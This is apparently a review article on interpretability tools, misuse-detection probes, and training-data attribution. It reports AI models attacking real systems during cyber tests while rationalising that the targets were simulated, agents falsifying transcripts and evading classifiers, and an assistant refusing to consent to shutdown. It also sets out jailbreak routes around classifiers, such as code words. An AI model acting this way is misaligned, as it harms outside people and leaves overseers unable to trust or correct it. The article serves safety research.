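| NLA on 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated | 44 actions (19%) had explanations suggesting that it was real |
| NLA on 2,430 answers describing the actions as harmless | 103 answers (4%) had a stable sign of rationalisation |

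The strongest evidence came from the first two rows. The fresh copies showed that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when it saw the evidence in isolation. Resampling showed that hints that the system was real changed what the model said much more than what it did. But when the researchers added a line that unambiguously identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model stopped trying to publish the package by the original route.

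The white-box results support the same conclusion but add little evidence. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It also acknowledges an innocent explanation for the signs of rationalisation. In those answers, the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so an NLA explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

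The verbaliser may also have added its own conclusions to the 19% figure. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually recognised the evidence as real. A verbaliser built from the same model or a closely related one might therefore have concluded from an activation about a payment page that the page was real, even if the model in the transcript hadn't. This hardly mattered in the auditing game, but here it could produce the discrepancy that the researchers were looking for.

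The investigators also studied an unreleased research model that had attacked outside systems. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it wouldn't proceed if it knew its target was real, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway. The NLA showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That difference may mean very little, because if the comparison group was only the remaining 15 answers, a signal that appears in 5% of answers would be missing from all 15 about half the time.

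Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Resampling gave a clear explanation without any analysis of the model's internals. The model had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When given more evidence that the company was real, it still contacted the company's website about two-thirds of the time. A notice that access was forbidden cut this rate to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was only reading pages. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

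Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is slightly odd when the worry is that the model's account of itself can't be trusted. White-box tools and resampling don't depend on the model's honesty, and in these cases resampling was much more informative than white-box tools. White-box tools might matter more when nobody can edit the situation convincingly enough to test a model's motives.

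They didn't help find the cause either. Anthropic had language models classify episodes from its training runs to look for biased reasoning, and found no single root cause. It then took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with additional exercises that reward behaviour such as giving up on an impossible task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in this version and 4.1 in the released model. This is the most useful result for correcting the fault, and it came from comparing the behaviour of the two versions.

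### The audits that gave no warning

Anthropic said its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, though it already knew that Mythos 5 could be reckless. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. White-box tools can't easily fill this kind of gap because they read the activations a model produces on particular inputs. If no test brings out a behaviour, those activations may show nothing unusual.

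In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. But in every harmful run, the model had correctly expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort a test in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks it is being judged, or worse if it thinks nothing in the situation is real. A measure that counts both beliefs as awareness can't be used to predict the direction of the bias.

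The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026, during tests in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An internal measure of awareness could help settle this if it separated the two kinds of thought, which the Opus 4.6 measure was not designed to do.

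### Investigations that relied on text

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, soon after its incident, AISI did not know when the model had understood that its actions were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI by recreating the evaluation, reading the model's reasoning and questioning it. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

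AISI's researchers reached these conclusions by studying behaviour and text, and their conclusions are close to Anthropic's about its own incidents. The researchers also found similar results in models from other companies. The agreement makes the diagnosis of biased reasoning more credible and is further evidence that white-box tools weren't necessary to reach it.

An even larger investigation, at OpenAI, also relied on text. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged,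 and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought.

This evidence suited the questions METR wanted to answer, such as who did what, how the agents divided up the work, and why they joined in. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and explained why they joined anyway. When a model openly states that it is breaking the rules, an NLA adds little evidence about whether the model knew. NLAs would also have been impractical at this scale. They are impractical even for a single long transcript, and METR had so much text that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

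However, text has weaknesses as evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Chains of thought are also useful only if models write down the reasoning that matters, and there are signs that they are doing so less.

### Checking the developer's work

Anthropic chose the Claude transcripts, ran the white-box tools and selected the explanations it published, and it has a commercial interest in reassuring results. Outsiders can't repeat the work through the public API because it doesn't provide activations. The models' behaviour can also be hard to reproduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the experiment with odd and even numbers doesn't seem to work through the public API, apparently because it depends on details of how the model is run.

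Anthropic's reports do include much that is unflattering. The company retracted its first account of the incidents and admitted that its audits had given it no warning. It also said it had been a mistake to leave certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, a choice it made partly because employees found the resulting model more usable. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript from the worst incident, so others can at least check its reading of the text. It also released NLAs for open models, which allowed outside researchers to document how often the explanations are false.

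This candour makes deliberate distortion less likely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers read the activations correctly. Anthropic says they sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Outside scrutiny also depends on the company's continued willingness to allow it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

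At least one outside group, METR, has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes. That experiment would provide the kind of causal evidence missing from the Russian-language case.

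Relying on a company for access can influence what investigators publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

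An outside group could check the white-box results without access to a company's weights. It could choose a set of transcripts, including some where the model had every reason to think it was in a simulation, and Anthropic could run its NLA on them and return the explanations. If the explanations for the simulation transcripts also suggested that the environment was real about 19% of the time, the figure for Mythos 5 would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

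## Detecting harmful requests from activations in deployed systems

Probes can often detect from a model's activations whether a request is harmful, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. A developer can then block the request without having to explain the model's behaviour. Google and Anthropic both use probes for this in commercial products. Probes are probably the most successful white-box method in practical use, although they are also one of the simplest.

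### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

By early 2025, interpretability researchers had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without much evidence that SAEs beat simpler tools at any useful task. That March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct comparison of the two at detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model past its safety training.

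The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe can put weight on every number in an activation, so it can easily learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do this. If one of those features represented harmful intent, the probe should keep working when the wording changed.

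The team trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts in both sets were decoys that contained harmful text but made a harmless request. A training decoy might ask how many words a harmful passage contained, while a test decoy might ask for synonyms of the passage's key words.

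On the unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary probe had about a 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

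Part of the problem was that SAEs lose information. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Harmful intent also might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have trouble.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the final comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the results slightly understate what SAEs contributed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without an SAE could expose such flaws about as well.

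Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer, though they didn't call them useless. They gave SAE research a lower priority, an early step in a wider change of strategy at DeepMind. Kantamneni and Engels tested SAE probes on many more datasets and reported in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that the probes did not consistently beat ordinary methods, even in difficult conditions. In the later audits described above, SAEs sometimes provided leads to investigate, but prompting usually worked better.

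### What a probe computes

A linear probe scores each token's activation with a weighted sum, as in the earlier toy example. The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to average over its tokens:

f = b + (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the list of weights, and b sets the cut-off. The function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score f into a probability. In the toy example, w is (1, 0, 1) and b is −3.5. The forgery request, with activation (2, 3, 5), scores 3.5, which gives a 97% probability of harm. The bread request, with activation (2, 0, 0), scores −1.5, which gives 18%.

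A probe adds very little computation because the model already has to compute the activations to write its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A text classifier as capable as the model it protects could double the cost of running the whole service.

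### From short prompts to a million tokens

Harmful requests are harder to detect in realistic traffic than in the 2025 test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests look a lot like questions that security staff and students ask every day, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

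The researchers trained most of the probes on just over 3,000 examples, all short. They tested the probes on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt, including attacks buried in very long collections of code. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, and compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
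|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages scores across all tokens, which dilutes the evidence. Suppose 50 tokens of a 100-token prompt score 8 and the rest score 0. The average is 4, above a cut-off of 3.5. If someone pastes the same request into 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to 0.004. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still add up to a large share of the total.

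The remedy was to compute a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and use the highest average as the prompt's score, so that harmless text elsewhere couldn't lower it. But this can cause false alarms on longer prompts, which have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one window in 100,000 did so, a prompt with a million windows would almost certainly contain at least one accidental high score. A probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts, while the ten-token version flagged 1.2%.

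Training directly on long prompts worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive.

On a measure that combined misses and false alarms, the windowed probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 3.7% for Flash-Lite, a smaller model. The probe came close to matching a good text classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The two also failed on different prompts. The probe missed 2.4% of already public jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On the attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed about twice as many as Flash.

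Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two classifiers. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the rest, about 8%, go to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes into Gemini based on this work. However, the published error rates come from test sets, and the windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation.

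### One correct alarm in a hundred

When Kramár and colleagues set the probes' cut-offs, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable because attacks are rare, and most alarms for a rare event are false even when the detector is very accurate.

Say one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the harmless ones. The probability that a flagged request is harmful is

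(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about one in a hundred. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would turn away 100 innocent users for each guilty one.

A slower, more careful second check can fix this, and it only has to run on the 10,099 flagged requests. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the false alarms. That leaves 94 attacks and 10 harmless requests, so about nine in ten of the remaining alarms are correct. If the second check uses 10,000 times as much compute per request as the probe, the two together use about 11 times as much as the probe alone. Running the second check on every request would use 10,000 times as much.

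This fix depends on the second check making different mistakes from the probe. If the harmless requests that fool the probe also tend to fool the second check, it might wrongly confirm 10% of the probe's false alarms. About 1,000 false alarms would then remain, and only one alarm in twelve would be correct. The second check also can't catch attacks that the probe let through. Developers therefore set the probe's cut-off low and accept more false alarms from it, since each one only requires some extra computation.

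### Anthropic's two-stage filter

Anthropic's current filter developed from an earlier one that did not use a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the earlier filter, in which one language model screened the user's prompt and another screened the reply. Both learned from synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and caused the protected model to refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

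Attackers got around this pair because each classifier saw only half of the conversation. For example, they had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that reads only the reply. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for a lightweight first stage that could select which conversations to send to it.

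In the final version, a linear probe reads activations from every layer while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry homework and only one goes on to ask about a weapon. A standard training method would teach the probe that the homework is 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position t in training by

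exp(zₜ) ÷ Σ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum covers all positions. If the homework scores −2 and the question about the weapon scores 3, their weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%. Training therefore concentrates on the harmful part and leaves the probe free to treat the homework as harmless. The averaging also prevents a single odd token from blocking a reply.

The researchers compared four designs, including their own rebuild of the original pair. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

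| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk flaws per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

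Comparing the last two rows gives the fairest measure of what the probe added, since both designs have two stages. Cost fell by a factor of eight, to about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which is a large and convincing gain.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers found five flaws in 569,000 attempts on the design without a probe and one in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the first rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 flaws on average, with a nearly even chance of one or none. The two designs also protected different Claude models.

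The probe didn't reduce refusals either. The version with two text classifiers refused less than the final one. Anthropic's advertised 87% drop is measured from the original system's 0.38%, but the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests. If one in 100,000 requests were harmful, at least 49 out of every 50 refusals by the final version would be mistakes. That is tolerable when a mistake only means a refused question, but it wouldn't be if the company reported each refused user to the police.

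There is some evidence that a probe detects things a text classifier doesn't. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. This may be true of some attacks, but Google's probe was easier to fool than a text classifier when attackers disguised their requests as stories.

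### Later filters and a new competitor

Anthropic kept using probes as the potential harm from misuse of its models grew. Probes monitor three categories of cybersecurity use in Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to *Section 3*, a summary of that part of the model's system card. As a further protection, Anthropic gave access only to vetted partners. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists monitoring as one of five types of safeguard that developers now use, along with access control, filtering the training data, further training, and evaluations before release.

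A newer method saves much of the compute that a probe saves, without needing a probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for harm right after it replies. The model reuses stored results from processing the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

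These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic blocking, but it is more reasonable for deciding which conversations a person should review first. Each assessment includes a priority score for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The method also improves automatically as the model improves. A probe is still faster, since it can stop a reply partway through.

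Both methods can fail if each conversation looks harmless by itself. Someone planning an attack could spread the work over many requests, none of which would justify a refusal. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports on a system that looks for such patterns among business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't retain, with the data staying in the customer's own cloud. The system entered public testing only in November 2026.

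### What a clean red-teaming record is worth

Red-teaming needs only one working jailbreak to prove that a filter has a fault, and that jailbreak often shows developers what to change, as the code-word attacks did for Anthropic. Red-teaming also tests parts of the system that evaluating the classifier alone would not cover. Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary software bugs can create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier is.

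A lack of successful attacks proves much less. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if nobody succeeds in n attempts, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final version, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions. By this rule, the success rate would be below about one in 66,000.

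But the attempts were not independent. Red-teamers try an idea, see how it fails and adjust it, so thousands of attempts may be variations on the same approach. If the 198,000 attempts amounted to 300 separate ideas, the upper bound would be 3/300, or 1%. Past attempts are also not a random sample of future ones. An attacker who discovers a jailbreak will reuse and share it, and the success rate can go from almost zero to almost 100% in a day. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophisticated attackers continuously test its safeguards and look for ways around them.

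Anthropic reported in February 2025 that its first prototype had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but a participant in a later bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in the first-generation system. The design with two text classifiers then went through 569,000 attempts in a bounty programme, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

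A more useful measure is therefore how much effort an attack takes. The red-teamer who found the one high-risk flaw in the final version estimated that it took 30 hours. That would put off a casual user, but a criminal group or a government could easily work that long. Automated attackers can be a misleading guide to this effort. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a model that received feedback over ten turns did worse than the same model making ten fresh first attempts, so its failures are weak evidence of what a skilled person could do.

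Performance on ordinary harmful requests and resistance to determined attackers are therefore separate questions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the first as "coverage" and the second as "adversarial robustness".

### Misuse by people and deception by models

All these filters are meant to detect people misusing a model. Detecting deception by the model is harder, even though a probe would use the same mathematics. An expert can read a request for malware and label it harmful, and a language model can write thousands of similar examples. But to label a reply as deceptive, someone has to know what the model was computing when it wrote the reply. Researchers couldn't determine this from the text when Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of 492.

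Natural examples are also very rare. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it caught the model doing things such as trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of cases. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples would take at least 10 million cases, and someone would have to recognise each example. Researchers can make examples by planting deception in a model, but a probe trained on those may learn traces of the planting instead.

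A user trying to evade a probe can influence the model's activations only through the text of a prompt, whereas training against a probe changes the model itself and can teach it to defeat the probe.

Progress is easier on misbehaviour that people can verify. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Researchers can often confirm the cheating by reading the code the model wrote, so they can label examples without knowing the model's motives. A probe trained on those labels could be a useful monitor, but it wouldn't necessarily detect a model that lies about something nobody can check.

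## Tracing a model's reply to its training examples

When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Anthropic's researchers found a plausible cause in its fine-tuning data, but they didn't report retraining the model without the suspected data. Training-data attribution tries to estimate the result of such an experiment, which is how the model would have behaved without a given example.

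### From a reweighted loss to a formula

An influence function measures how a model changes when one training example gets slightly more or less weight. Researchers estimate the effect of removing the example by assuming that this change continues in a straight line until the weight reaches zero. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017.

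Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the example z. To change the weight of one example, add ε times its loss to the average:

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where J(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N removes the original. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

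∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

If ε changes slightly, θ has to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the size of the move:

H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how much the example's loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training on the example pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into the distance the parameters move. The same push moves them less in directions where the loss curves sharply, because a small move there would make the model much worse on the rest of the data.

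To get from parameters to behaviour, researchers choose a measurement f, such as the log-probability of a particular reply, and multiply by its gradient:

influence on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive value means that more weight on the example would make the reply more likely.

### Removing 6 from 1, 2 and 6

Suppose the training data are 1, 2 and 6, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, which is 3. At that point, the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1, so dθ/dε = 3. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2. The correct new estimate is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

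The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the distance, because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Dropping the 6 removes both its pull on the estimate, which is 1, and a third of the curvature. The remaining curvature is 2/3, so the estimate moves by 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5.

For any set of N numbers, the predicted shift is (mean − x)/N and the true one is (mean − x)/(N − 1). The prediction is therefore a third too small with three examples but only 0.1% too small with a thousand, because each example then contributes very little of the curvature. Removing many examples at once makes the error large again. If 20% of the data is removed, the predicted shift is 20% too small, however large the dataset is.

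### Approximating the Hessian, or avoiding it

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's exact Hessian would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which is too many to store or invert. The formula also needs a separate gradient for every candidate training example, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

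The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best θ, but developers usually stop earlier, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a better-behaved substitute for the Hessian and added a constant λ along its diagonal, a step called damping. In the example with three numbers, λ = 1 would halve the predicted shift, so the estimate would be 2.5 instead of 2.

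Damping ensures that the calculation always gives a result, but it changes what the result measures. The result is now roughly how the model would change if the example got more weight while the parameters and outputs had to stay close to their present values. This leaves out any larger reorganisation of the network that the example helped to cause earlier in training.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists three common ways to make the calculation practical: approximating the Hessian, projecting gradients, and following the training run.

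Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). This method ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature along each main direction the two matrices define.

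Gradient projection compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, usually random combinations of its entries. These lists roughly preserve the angles between gradients, so researchers can compare the lists instead of the full gradients.

Gradient tracing does without the Hessian. TracIn, the best-known version, goes back through the training run and adds up the following product for every step that used the example:

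learning rate × (gradient of the loss on the example · gradient of the loss on the reply)

The product is large when a step that improves the model's prediction of the example also makes the reply more likely. TracIn measures the immediate effect of each step but not how later training changed it.

### A model that didn't want to be shut down

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a network with more than about 300 million parameters. The best-known result from the larger models studied since concerns an assistant that refused when a user asked it to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed "living and learning".

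For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about Israeli coalition politics. These passages shared little with the reply beyond words such as "continue" and "existing." For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

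Grosse and colleagues also found this trend towards abstraction across languages. When they translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, English passages influenced the translations more strongly in larger models. But even in the largest models, a passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the reply came before those related to the prompt. For example, training on "Paris is the capital of France" should do little to help a model complete "The capital of France is".

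The shutdown result suggests that the model was imitating stories about characters who face death rather than planning to survive, and Grosse and colleagues draw the same conclusion about role-playing in general. This conclusion is reasonable but far from certain. The assistant had been fine-tuned, but the calculation covered only the pretrained model, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining text. They also checked their estimates against the damped version of the question, not retrained models.

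### Checking the estimates by retraining

The standard test of attribution is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each one, and record the result. They rank the results and compare that ranking with the one the attribution method predicted. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

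| Number removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |

Every prediction is wrong, but the order is right, so the score is a perfect 1.

For large networks, the usual approximations do badly on this test. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma 2B, a small language model. EK-FAC and a projection method predicted the effect on the model's test losses no better than chance. The paper's own method, MAGIC, scored 0.97. It treats the weight of every example as an input to the training run and works backwards through each step to calculate exactly how the final result depends on that weight. One such calculation can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

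Explaining a single reply with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The method also requires that small changes in the data change the trained model smoothly, which often means adjusting the training procedure beforehand. Its accuracy falls as the share of training data removed grows from 1% towards 20%, as expected of a straight-line estimate.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. It attributed this to approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. MAGIC's success suggests that approximation was a large part of the problem. But MAGIC predicts losses after small random deletions, whereas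 an auditor wants to remove a behaviour by deleting the most suspicious examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data in language models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a test closer to what an auditor needs. They trained small language models in pairs, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without any sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, so the removed sentences had evidently made a difference. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

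With the best method for each pattern, removed sentences made up 86% of the top ten for phrases like "There are few cars", about half for two other patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, they made up at most 35%. Many of the other top sentences were still relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" can also teach a model which pronoun goes with "boy". So the scores are informative, but someone who deleted the top ten would often delete the wrong sentences.

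### Twelve methods and little agreement

An auditor also has to decide which method to trust. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods were of four kinds, based on gradients, the model's activations, text embeddings from separate models, and shared words. The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it passed 65% only between those based on shared words and those based on embeddings.

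Even among gradient-based methods, the overall rankings produced with and without the Hessian had almost no correlation, although one method's scores could still predict fairly well which of two documents the other would select. The study didn't retrain any models to establish which method was right, but methods that rank the same documents so differently can't all be good at estimating the effect of removing them. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

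### When a model writes its own training data

The formula assumes a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning each new batch of replies comes from the updated model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each reply therefore affects both the weights and the data the model later generates.

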